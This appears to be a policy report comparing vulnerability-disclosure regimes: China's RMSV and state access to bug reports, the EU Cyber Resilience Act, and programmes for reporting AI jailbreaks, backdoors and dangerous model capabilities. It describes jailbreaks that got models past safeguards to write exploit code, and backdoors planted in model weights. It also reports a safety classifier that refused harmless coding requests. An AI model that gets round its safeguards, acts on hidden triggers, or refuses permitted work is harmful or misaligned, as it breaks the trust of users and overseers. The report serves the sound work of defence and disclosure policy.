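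The board found no evidence that the Chinese government knew of Log4Shell before the public did, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence China knew of Log4j*. But if Alibaba had reported the flaw to MIIT within two days of telling Apache, MIIT would have known by 26 November, two weeks before the official update. MIIT could have used those weeks to protect Chinese networks, or another agency could have used them to break into foreign ones.

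### Where a report goes

MIIT receives reports through a platform usually called the National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), which opened on the day the rule took effect. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists specialist sections for general network products, industrial control systems, mobile apps and internet-connected vehicles. Cary and Del Rosso found another section for Chinese-made technology that the government uses. The NVDB does not publish vulnerabilities. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number can access it, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

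Article 7 requires the platform to pass reports to two other bodies. One is a notification centre under the Ministry of Public Security, which hacks targets inside China as part of its police work. The other is CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team, whose work is mainly defensive. CNCERT/CC has incident-response arrangements with 31 countries and runs an older public database, the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD).

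CNVD gives its partner organisations early warning of vulnerabilities so that they can protect their customers. Cary and Del Rosso considered three of these partners worrying. One is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is Beijing Topsec, a Chinese military contractor that investigators have linked to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer. The third is a centre that researches attack as well as defence at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has ties to military hacking campaigns.

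The Ministry of State Security also collects vulnerabilities through a separate database, the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), which its 13th Bureau oversees. The CNNVD relies on private companies known as technical support units. A company in the top tier must employ at least twenty vulnerability researchers, submit at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, including five critical ones, and send warnings about ten critical vulnerabilities that it has seen attackers use. The number of support units grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023.

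Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimum requirements and calculated that these companies employ at least 1,190 researchers and supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, of which at least 141 are critical. These totals assume that every company meets its quota. Nobody outside the system has counted the actual submissions, because the database credits its published entries to public sources.

The two systems overlap. Of the 103 companies that Cary and Del Rosso identified on membership lists for MIIT's databases, 48 also supply CNNVD, the State Security database. Article 10 of the RMSV lists the China Information Security Evaluation Center, the public name of the body that runs CNNVD, among the places where finders should consider reporting flaws. A Chinese researcher who follows this advice may therefore report a flaw directly to an intelligence service.

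### How strong the evidence of offensive use is

The documents show that intelligence and military contractors belong to organisations with access to the reports, but not that any particular report went from MIIT to a hacking team. Cary and Del Rosso infer that reports reach such teams, arguing that organisations with offensive duties would be negligent to ignore such useful material. This is a reasonable inference about any intelligence service, but it does not establish how detailed the shared reports are or how long before a patch they arrive.

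Evidence from before 2021 makes the inference more credible. Recorded Future, an American security company, found that the State Security database published vulnerabilities after 13 days on average but consistently took longer over the most dangerous ones. In one case Chinese hackers used a flaw during the delay. After Recorded Future described the pattern, it found that the database's operators had altered some past records, according to *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, an article in The Record, a news site that Recorded Future owns.

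In a similar case, the organisers of the 2018 Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking competition, reported the flaw behind a prize-winning attack to Apple, as is customary. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* recounts that someone used the flaw for espionage almost from the moment of its discovery until Apple issued a fix. The competition took place three years before the RMSV, so the case shows that Chinese agencies were willing to exploit a flaw during an embargo, but not that MIIT's database now supplies them with flaws.

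The evidence since 2021 is more ambiguous. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the new rule. Cary and Del Rosso concede that less than a year of data cannot establish a trend. The increase might also have come from the hackers buying more vulnerabilities or getting better at finding them.

Cary and Del Rosso also noticed that CNVD published only ten vulnerabilities in industrial control systems in 2022, down from several hundred a year between 2018 and 2020. They suspect that MIIT was failing to pass reports to the companies that could fix them, since a patch would normally have led to publication. One foreign company told them it was sending its own bugs to MIIT but hearing nothing about the bugs others had found in its products. But CNVD may have been waiting for slow repairs, and one company's experience is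 weak evidence. If they are right, withholding the reports does harm even if the state never uses them for hacking, because the unfixed flaws leave its own power stations exposed.

### The case for the rule

MIIT says the RMSV's main purpose is to maintain national cybersecurity and keep important networks running safely. The ministry argued that news of a vulnerability can spread quickly and put many users at risk. It added that the Cybersecurity Law already required vendors to fix flaws and report them to the authorities, so the new rule mainly added a time limit and a procedure. The ministry's 2019 draft named prompt patching as an aim, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) shows. The draft also cited the National Security Law as a legal basis, but the final version dropped that reference.

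China had a serious patching problem. In 2015 the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 examined more than two million websites and found vulnerabilities in 43.9% of them. Owners repaired only 4.7% after receiving a warning. The Strategist, published by an Australian think tank that is often critical of Beijing, cites these figures as evidence that the rule has a genuine defensive purpose. Chinese leaders also believed that foreign intelligence services were already using such flaws against them. Vendors that ignore researchers may respond more quickly to a ministry.

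The database could also help defenders before a patch exists, because security companies that see a report early can write rules to detect attacks that use the flaw. Cary and Del Rosso consider this a possible advantage over the American system, in which a security company often learns of a zero-day only when it is published or used against a customer. But they could not confirm that Chinese security companies see the reports early. MIIT's mobile-app database does have a team that helps companies with repairs.

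Cary and Del Rosso are sceptical that early reports do much for defence overall. They cite figures from the security company Mandiant suggesting that vendors took about nine days to patch a reported flaw in 2018 and 2019, which leaves a government little time to protect anyone. A quick patch also makes the flaw less useful to a hacker, but attackers still have the advantage, because an intelligence service may need only one successful intrusion, whereas a ministry has to protect thousands of organisations to make a noticeable difference.

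The rule probably serves both purposes. Article 4 forbids any "organization or individual" to use vulnerabilities to endanger network security, and Article 11 requires organisations that look for vulnerabilities to prevent leaks, but none of the sixteen articles limits what a state agency may do with the reports it receives.

### Effects on research and trust

Many observers feared that the RMSV would discourage Chinese researchers from reporting bugs to foreign companies. Scott and colleagues looked for this effect in companies' public acknowledgments of people who reported vulnerabilities. They examined 14,740 entries from Apple, 4,355 from Microsoft and smaller sets from Red Hat, VMware and F5. They found no significant change linked to the rule at Apple or VMware.

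The number of vulnerabilities Microsoft credited to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. The new reporting duty had just appeared in draft, so it seemed a plausible cause. Scott and colleagues used the earlier pattern and reports from other countries to estimate how many credits Chinese organisations would have received without the draft. The actual number over the following months was about 61% lower than the estimate.

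Nearly all of the fall, however, came from one company, 360. It earned 691 of the 1,090 Chinese credits before July 2020, and only 11 credits afterwards. The United States had placed 360 on the Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign companies, on 5 June 2020. American sanctions therefore seem a better explanation than the Chinese rule. The data have limits, since Microsoft's unattributed reports rose at the same time, and 360 may have continued to report for a while without public credit. Even so, governments that want to keep reports moving across borders should look at their sanctions as well as their disclosure laws.

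The RMSV has also affected trust in the other direction. Microsoft runs a programme that gives security companies in many countries advance details of the flaws it is about to patch, so they can prepare protection for customers. In July 2025 hackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to China, attacked its SharePoint software around the time of a patch, and some suspected a leak from the programme. In August Microsoft said it had reduced access for companies in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. These companies would no longer receive demonstration attack code, and would get a general written description when the patch came out.

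Microsoft gave Chinese companies less detail, and gave it later, but did not end all contact, so reports that it had cut them off were partly right. Nobody has publicly proved that a member of the programme leaked the SharePoint flaws, but Microsoft did not need proof to change its policy. Once the law in a partner's country requires disclosure to the state, a vendor has to plan as though the state will learn whatever it tells the partner. The rule may also harm China itself, because Chinese customers of those security companies may now get protection later.

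### Europe's narrower duty

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) also obliges vendors to report vulnerabilities to public authorities, but only those that attackers are already using. A vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Clewline's *Article 14 Vulnerability Reporting*, a compliance guide last reviewed in April 2026, presents the time limits and the September 2026 start date as settled law.

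The European duty to report often begins much later than China's, although its limit is 24 hours rather than two days. In the Log4Shell case, public reports of attacks appeared on 9 December 2021. Under the European Act, a vendor that saw them and knew attackers were exploiting its product would have had to send a warning by about 10 December, when Apache released its update. China's rule, if it applied to Alibaba, would have required a report by 26 November.

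The early European reports also contain less detail. The 24-hour warning does not have to explain how the flaw works, and the 72-hour notification covers only the flaw's general nature and the measures users can take. The full description can wait until after a remedy exists, when it is much less useful to an attacker.

Critics nevertheless feared that European governments would misuse the reports. In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that intelligence agencies could exploit the flaws and that hackers would want to steal the collected reports. They asked for an explicit ban on using the reports for surveillance or attack. In 2021, Katie Moussouris, who helped develop modern disclosure programmes, had told The Record that she thought the biggest danger of China's rule was that other countries would copy it and each build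 up a store of unpatched bugs for their adversaries to steal.

The final Act lets a national response team delay passing on a sensitive report in exceptional circumstances. This reduces the risk of leaks but would not stop an intelligence service that obtained the report from using it. The Act's better protection is that it covers only flaws that attackers already know about. A government could still copy the attackers' method, but defenders would already be alert.

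### What makes a reporting duty protective

Four features of a reporting duty help to show whether it protects people or supplies the state with weapons: what triggers a report, how much detail the report contains, who receives it and what they may do with it.

| Test | China's RMSV | EU Cyber Resilience Act | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The vendor learns of any vulnerability in its product | The vendor learns that attackers are using the vulnerability | No general duty on companies or researchers |
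| Detail | Technical characteristics, harm and scope within two days | A brief warning first, with the full description after a remedy | Whatever the reporter chooses to send |
| Recipient | MIIT, then the police ministry and CNCERT/CC | A national response team and ENISA | The vendor, and a coordinator if anyone asks for one |
| Limits on use | None on state agencies | Response teams may delay circulation | An internal review decides whether agencies disclose flaws that they find |

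China's rule does badly on all four tests, although the details it requires do not include attack code. The European Act does well on the first two and reasonably well on the third. The American system by law gives the government the least information, but Scott and colleagues point out that there is little public documentation of how agencies handle vulnerabilities that companies share with them voluntarily.

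A rival government cannot give the four tests equal weight. It can learn the trigger and the required detail by reading another country's law, and it can partly check who receives the reports, as Cary and Del Rosso did with public membership lists. It can hardly ever check how an intelligence service uses a report. A promise not to exploit shared findings is therefore worth much less than an arrangement that delivers them too late, or with too little detail, to exploit.

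### AI products and capability findings

China has begun to extend its system to AI. In December 2025, a database for vulnerabilities in AI products opened with MIIT's backing, alongside the ministry's existing ones for cars, apps and industrial equipment. The RMSV covers all software, so it easily applies to ordinary coding errors in AI applications. A jailbreak is harder to classify because, although it affects a specific product and version, the developer may have no complete fix to announce.

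AI could also increase the number of vulnerabilities that enter the older databases. In 2026 the company 360 claimed that its AI systems were finding previously unknown flaws. The company has plenty of expertise, as its earlier record with Microsoft shows, and it has wanted such a tool for years. In 2017 its chief executive described vulnerabilities as "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". He also called technology for finding and exploiting them automatically an "assassin's mace", a Chinese term for a weapon that can overcome a stronger opponent.

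Outsiders have good reason to doubt the scale of 360's claims until other companies confirm the bugs, because 360 sells security products and benefits from appearing to match American AI companies. Outsiders could check Anthropic's work because Mozilla confirmed 112 Firefox bugs. 360's claims are harder to check, since Microsoft now publicly credits it with few bugs and Article 9 stops it from showing unpublished flaws to independent foreign testers. These obstacles would exist even if the claims were entirely true, so the lack of outside confirmation is only weak evidence against them.

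The number of Firefox bugs that Anthropic sent to Mozilla was more than three times the minimum that a top-tier Chinese support unit must supply to the State Security database each year. If Chinese companies can find bugs at a similar rate with a tool of this kind, they will easily meet quotas designed for teams of twenty researchers, and the agencies will have many more flaws to choose from.

The RMSV does not cover a capability finding as such. Suppose a Chinese developer discovers that its model can take over a company's network unaided. The model has no defect, so the developer has no vulnerability to describe under Article 7 and no patch to send its customers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for some public services, but they mainly concern content and data. No Chinese rule clearly requires a developer to tell the state that its model has acquired a dangerous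 capability. The European Act's reporting duty has the same gap, because it also depends on a vulnerability in a product.

The Chinese government might still learn of the capability indirectly. If the developer used the model to search Chinese software for bugs, the vendors would have to report each one to MIIT, and officials would notice a sudden rise in reports. Officials could also ask the developer, which would probably answer, given what happened to Alibaba. A foreign government would learn much less. Article 9 would prevent the developer from sharing the unpublished bugs with it, although the article does not forbid the developer from announcing that its model can find them.

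## Reporting flaws in AI systems to their developers

Someone who discovers a jailbreak can at least report it to a company that can act on it. Researchers who wanted to extend coordinated disclosure to AI therefore focused on flaws. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, said that people who found flaws either emailed the developer and never learned what happened, or posted the flaw on social media to shame the company.

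### A standard report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) is the proposal that most closely follows software vulnerability disclosure. Longpre wrote it with 33 co-authors, and the group came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the institute that houses CERT/CC.

Under this proposal, the finder fills in a standard flaw report. Longpre and Appel list its main fields: the system, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policies the behaviour breaks, and tags that help the developer set priorities. If the flaw concerns a model's output, the finder should also report how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

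Software vulnerability reports rarely need to include a success rate, but AI reports usually do, because a model may respond differently to the same prompt each time. If a jailbreak works once in twenty attempts, a developer who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong and may dismiss a valid report.

Even a reproducible error is not always worth reporting. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects the filter to miss some messages, so a report about one of them is of little use, but a report of a reliable way to get any message past the filter would be useful.

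Longpre and his co-authors also want developers to run proper disclosure programmes. Many companies offer only an email address for reports. They propose a system that accepts anonymous reports and lets finders track the repair, along with a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow published rules. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering and automated data collection, and a broad reading of those terms could cover ordinary testing. The promise not to ban researchers matters because they need an account to test a model that runs only on the company's servers.

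Legislators have been slow to protect a related group, security researchers who use AI to test other systems. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten American state bills, four of which had become law, and found that none gave these researchers a safe harbour. None of the bills made researchers liable either, but developers with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks may refuse more of the researchers' requests.

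The most ambitious part of the 2025 proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone who could help. Besides the model's developer, that might include companies that supplied training data, websites that host models, app makers and government agencies. The centre would set a date for telling the public and consider requests to postpone it. It would struggle to find everyone affected, since companies often build AI models into their products without saying so.

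### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Cattell and colleagues had proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure a year earlier, mainly to settle arguments about whether a model is misbehaving. They would judge each report against the model card, in which the developer states the model's purpose and limits. A behaviour would count as a flaw if it fell outside what the developer promised in the card.

The finder would submit examples of the model's inputs and outputs, which the developer would check and compare with the model card. The developer could reject the report because the examples did not support the claim or were unrepresentative, or because the card excluded the problem. When a software vendor rejects a report, the finder can do little except publish it. Under this process, the finder could appeal to an independent adjudication panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data and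 settle the dispute privately.

The panel is a good idea, because often only the developer has enough data to show whether a problem is real. The card is a weaker basis, since a developer could avoid most complaints by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that Mistral, a French developer, had published a card too sparse for their process because it intended others to adapt its model. As a partial remedy, they would expand the card's scope once enough people used a model for some purpose, so that flaws in that use would count even if the developer had never intended it.

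They also propose that developers keep the examples and retest later versions, because an old flaw can return when a model changes. Outsiders cannot easily do this themselves, because companies update hosted models without showing users a version number, and a finder can no longer demonstrate the original problem after it is fixed.

### What developers accepted in 2026

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both authors have reported jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. They know the process well, but also have an interest in better terms for testers.

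| Developer | Route for jailbreak reports | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (biology) | Paid programme for accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic (hacking) | Unpaid programme for Fable 5, open to anyone | Publication once the finder and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
| OpenAI (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) | Paid programme for accepted applicants | A secrecy agreement covers all prompts and findings |
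| Google DeepMind | Feedback forms inside its products | No guarantee of a response |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No published process |
| Meta | Excluded from its disclosure programme | None |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful biological questions. Participants may say they belong to the programme, but need Anthropic's consent to reveal any jailbreak, including one it has already fixed. Some secrecy is clearly justified, because such a jailbreak could help someone make a biological weapon. But unlike an embargo on a software bug, this agreement has no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it is unclear whether participants may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw.

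They suggest keeping harmful outputs and full prompts secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers would also be free to tell governments and other affected developers. This seems a reasonable compromise, because it would restore some of the pressure a deadline puts on a vendor without publishing instructions for an attack.

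Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks already comes close. Finders sign no secrecy agreement and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone for nearly three weeks. Anthropic announced the open programme on the day the government lifted the controls. The timing supports their explanation, although publishing flaws is also a much older practice in computer security than in biology.

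Finders may get no answer from other developers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suspect that some companies avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them later. That is speculation, and an understaffed safety team could also fail to reply.

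Longpre and colleagues surveyed twelve reporting systems, and their findings are slightly less bleak. Google's bug bounty accepts reports of three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Nine of the twelve allow public disclosure, but only three let the finder remain anonymous. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes.

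### Who grades severity

Most developers grade jailbreaks in their own models, often with criteria the finder cannot see. They have a reason to be lenient with themselves, since they like to advertise how well their safeguards resist outside testers. Different companies can also grade the same jailbreak quite differently.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It combines four scores:

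- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, the overall level is 0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which graders may raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if a narrow and unreliable jailbreak exposed a critical vulnerability in widely used software.

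Anthropic illustrates the scale with the Log4Shell vulnerability. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner can detect the vulnerability. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible, but it makes severity depend on what other companies have released. A jailbreak of an American model could drop a level because a Chinese developer had published a model with the same ability and weak or no safeguards.

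The Amazon case shows why a common scale would be useful. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak had made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write exploit code for one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it considered the jailbreak minor, while the US government had considered it serious enough to justify export controls. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging its own product, and the draft scale does not name an outside grader.

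*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities. It covers the capability gained, its scope and how easy the jailbreak is to deploy. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, wants the US government to collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally and assess their severity, and the NSA to help run monthly meetings with developers. Government grading would remove the developers' conflict of interest, but the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so Chinese companies would probably distrust the arrangement, much as American companies distrust China's MIIT.

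### Passing a flaw on to other developers

A finder who reports a flaw found in several companies' systems to only one of them has to rely on that company to tell the others. The Frontier Model Forum set up a channel for this in March 2025. Its member companies agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities, threats to their models, and flaws such as jailbreaks (*FMF Information Sharing*). By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

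Longpre and colleagues nevertheless found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. Both accounts may be true, because the Forum's exchanges are confidential and outsiders cannot see how often companies use them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on this use to be made public, which would place very little burden on the members.

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, a common reporting form that relieves developers of the job of passing reports on. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing such material can be a crime, so a finder who answers yes to the third question gets directions to the proper authorities instead of an upload button. Everyone else fills in six required fields and up to 24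 optional ones, compared with 53 fields in the longest existing form the team examined.

FLARE-AI then produces a report that other organisations' software can read and suggests recipients based on the affected product, but the finder decides who gets it. By default the system keeps no copy, so it does not build up a store of unfixed flaws that someone could steal.

People who find flaws can report them to CERT/CC. Its staff review each report and contact the affected companies if it merits wider action, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue a CVE identifier and a public notice. CERT/CC is very similar to the centre described in the 2025 proposal, with the advantage that it already exists.

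It is too early to tell whether any of this speeds up repairs. According to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, the system was a demonstration when it opened in July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations. For other recipients, finders had to download the report and send it themselves.

### Whether jailbreaks suit disclosure at all

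Google has argued that disclosure programmes are unsuited to jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". On this view, a 90-day deadline makes little sense. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote this explanation, reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

The Amazon case partly supports them. Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Software patches don't normally make a program refuse legitimate work, so AI developers have a better reason than most vendors to hesitate over a fix.

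Google is right about the wider problem. Fixing one jailbreak does not fix the others, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them. In earlier research, either Barton-Cooper or Gleave used simple methods that were already public to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested.

The fact that developers will never run out of jailbreaks to fix is a poor reason not to accept reports of them. Software companies never run out of bugs either, and they still fix the ones people report. Developers also need examples of successful jailbreaks for the long-term work of preventing them. Google's present arrangement is particularly weak because its feedback buttons let users complain about one answer but not explain the method that produced it. Google would lose little by adding a private channel for reports, even if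 it didn't promise a complete fix by a fixed date.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the narrower objection that a CVE identifier should mark a specific weakness that somebody can fix. NVIDIA argues that a model that responds badly to a hostile prompt is still doing what its training produced, and that the same kind of attack works on models in general, so an identifier would not help users. It compares the model to a database that leaks information because a badly written website passes on an attacker's queries, in which case the identifier should go to the website because it contains the bug.

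An early case fits this argument quite well. Cattell and colleagues describe the first CVE for a problem caused by a machine-learning model, which was part of an email security product. Attackers could use the scores the product revealed to build a copy of its model. The remedy was to make the product reveal less information, without changing the model.

However, NVIDIA's argument is about labels and does not justify refusing private reports. If anything, a flaw common to many models makes it more important to tell several developers at once. CERT/CC's willingness to issue identifiers for flaws reported through FLARE-AI can also be consistent with NVIDIA's position, if each identifier names an affected product and comes with instructions for that product's users.

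### A flaw in American and Chinese models

A researcher in London might discover a jailbreak that works on both an American and a Chinese model. This is plausible because flaws can carry over between systems with similar training data or designs, according to Ruth Appel, another of the 2025 paper's lead authors. It is unclear how often this happens between American and Chinese models. Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K2.7 showed that the Chinese model had a similar ability, but not that the same jailbreak worked on it.

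None of the existing channels clearly reaches the Chinese developer. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director told a US congressional subcommittee that the Forum's six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). All six are American. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other leading AI companies, but has not said whether that includes Chinese ones. FLARE-AI's designers consulted 49 experts, none of them from a Chinese developer, and acknowledge that most came from North America and Europe. Nothing in FLARE-AI's design excludes China, though. Its code is open, anyone can add recipients, and a finder can download a report and send it to any company.

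It is also unclear whether Chinese developers accept reports of jailbreaks from abroad. Barton-Cooper and Gleave discuss only American companies, so their criticism is not evidence either way about firms such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. A researcher with such a report could write to the company directly or ask CERT/CC to try contacting it.

Whether a researcher is allowed to tell a Chinese company about a flaw may depend on how the American developer learned of it. Under the rules of Anthropic's open programme, the researcher could tell other affected companies, which would seem to include Chinese ones. A researcher who had submitted a biological jailbreak under a secrecy agreement would need permission, so the most dangerous jailbreaks are the hardest to report across a border.

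A Chinese researcher could report the jailbreak to the American developer. But if the RMSV covers jailbreaks, its limits on sharing unpublished details abroad would keep the researcher from asking CERT/CC to check which other models had the flaw.

American companies may object that, under the RMSV, telling a Chinese developer about a flaw amounts to telling the Chinese government, which would learn a way past an American model's safeguards. This knowledge would be useful mainly if the American model could do something that China's own models could not, since a state with access to a model's weights does not need a jailbreak to use it. AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones suggests that American models do have such a lead, but that it lasts only months.

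Notifying the developers one at a time could reduce the risk further. When a company fixes a hosted model, every user gets the fix at once, and attackers have no old copy to attack or compare with the new one. A finder could therefore tell the American developer first and the Chinese developer once the American fix was running, or the reverse if the Chinese model were more capable. The second company's users would remain exposed for a few weeks longer, and a determined agency might still find a variant that the first fix missed. Even so, this seems safer than sharing a software vulnerability, because many machines stay unpatched long after a software fix is released.

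Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose instead that an independent clearinghouse notify every affected developer and "relevant government entities" simultaneously. This is fairer and simpler when all the developers are in friendly countries. If a jailbreak also worked on Chinese models, the clearinghouse would have to decide whether the Chinese government was a relevant entity, and simultaneous notice would give both governments a working jailbreak before any developer had fixed the flaw.

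The two countries would also disagree about whether some behaviours are flaws. An American user might consider a model's refusal to discuss a politically sensitive event a defect, while Chinese rules might require it. Longpre and colleagues concede that any definition of a flaw involves choices about acceptable behaviour. A shared channel would do better to begin with jailbreaks that help people attack computer networks or make weapons of mass destruction, since neither government wants the public to have such help.

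### Open-weight models already downloaded

A flaw is much harder to repair once people have downloaded the model. Its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot withdraw the old copies or make anyone replace them. People who want the harmful behaviour have a reason to keep the old version, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Notification can still help honest users. The centre in the 2025 proposal would alert the websites that host models, and those sites could attach a warning or offer the corrected version first. A hospital that runs an open-weight model as a chatbot could restrict who uses it, watch for suspicious requests and filter its answers, much as NVIDIA recommends for applications in general. These measures work even if the developer is in another country and never replies, but they protect only the hospital's own service. A criminal could still run the same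 model at home without them.

NVIDIA makes one exception to its rule about identifiers, for backdoors planted by tampering with a model's training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. A CVE may be worthwhile in this case because the compromised weights are a specific file that users can identify and delete, which makes the exception well suited to open-weight models. If an American laboratory found a backdoor in a popular Chinese model, a public notice naming the file would protect companies in both countries without revealing the trigger. Whoever planted the backdoor would learn that someone had found it, but could do little to stop people from deleting the file.

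## Reporting dangerous capabilities when there is no patch

Users can delete a compromised model file, and a developer can retrain a model that falls for a jailbreak. These remedies do little when tests show that a model can break into a power company's network, because other developers will probably build models that can do the same. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues proposed a scheme for such findings called Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities. It keeps the private report and the embargo of software disclosure, but defenders use the embargo to prepare for the danger instead of writing a patch.

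### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

The finder may be a developer's own testing team, a contractor such as the evaluation group METR, an outside researcher or a government institute. It reports to a coordinator, preferably an office inside the US government, which judges how urgent the finding is and passes it to defenders. O'Brien and colleagues want the government to organise these defenders in advance into working groups, one for each kind of danger. The health department would lead on biological weapons, for example, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on hacking. The coordinator itself would lead on models that operate without human control, because no existing agency was an obvious choice.

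A report would identify the model and describe the developer's dangerous-capability tests, their results, the developer's planned precautions and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, which are trade secrets that a thief could use to build a competing system. O'Brien and colleagues expected between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, most of them from five to ten companies. They thought an office of 15 people with a budget of about $8 million a year could handle them.

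The scheme responds to four gaps. The evaluation gap was that tests were unreliable and nobody had agreed which results should cause alarm. The reporting gap was that companies feared officials would leak their secrets, and a tester who got a model to reveal classified nuclear information might break the law by receiving it. The coordination gap was that no office had both the job of passing reports on and the staff to do it. The defence gap was that no agency was clearly responsible for responding to some dangers. The scheme deals mainly with the last three. O'Brien and colleagues take it as given that testing methods will improve, which is a large assumption.

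The reporting gap has since widened. In 2024, an order by President Biden required developers to send some test results to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, in *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, asked Congress to require such reports by law and to fund the bureau as coordinator. But President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the one he signed in June 2026 is voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A classified testing process will determine which models are capable enough at hacking to qualify for early review, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* still called on governments to make capability reporting mandatory.

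The 2026 order creates a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. According to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, its job is to validate what AI-assisted scans find and manage the distribution of patches. For biological risks from AI, by contrast, government and industry have no established channel for sharing information, partly because real cases are rare and the relevant intelligence is highly secret, as Hersman (2026) points out in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*.

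Companies have promised little about reporting dangerous capabilities that have no patch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy for a model that reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk the developer has not reduced. Even then, the company would only "aim to share relevant information" with governments where it judged this appropriate.

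### From a test result to a safer network

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a hypothetical case. A company tests a new model partway through training and discovers that the model can find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure unaided. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA checks the evaluation, finds the results alarming and alerts the National Security Council, which advises the president. Meanwhile, the company improves its security against theft and restricts use of the model.

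Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to search several kinds of infrastructure for vulnerabilities and get them patched. A year later, an adversary builds a model with similar abilities and attacks American infrastructure, with minimal effect.

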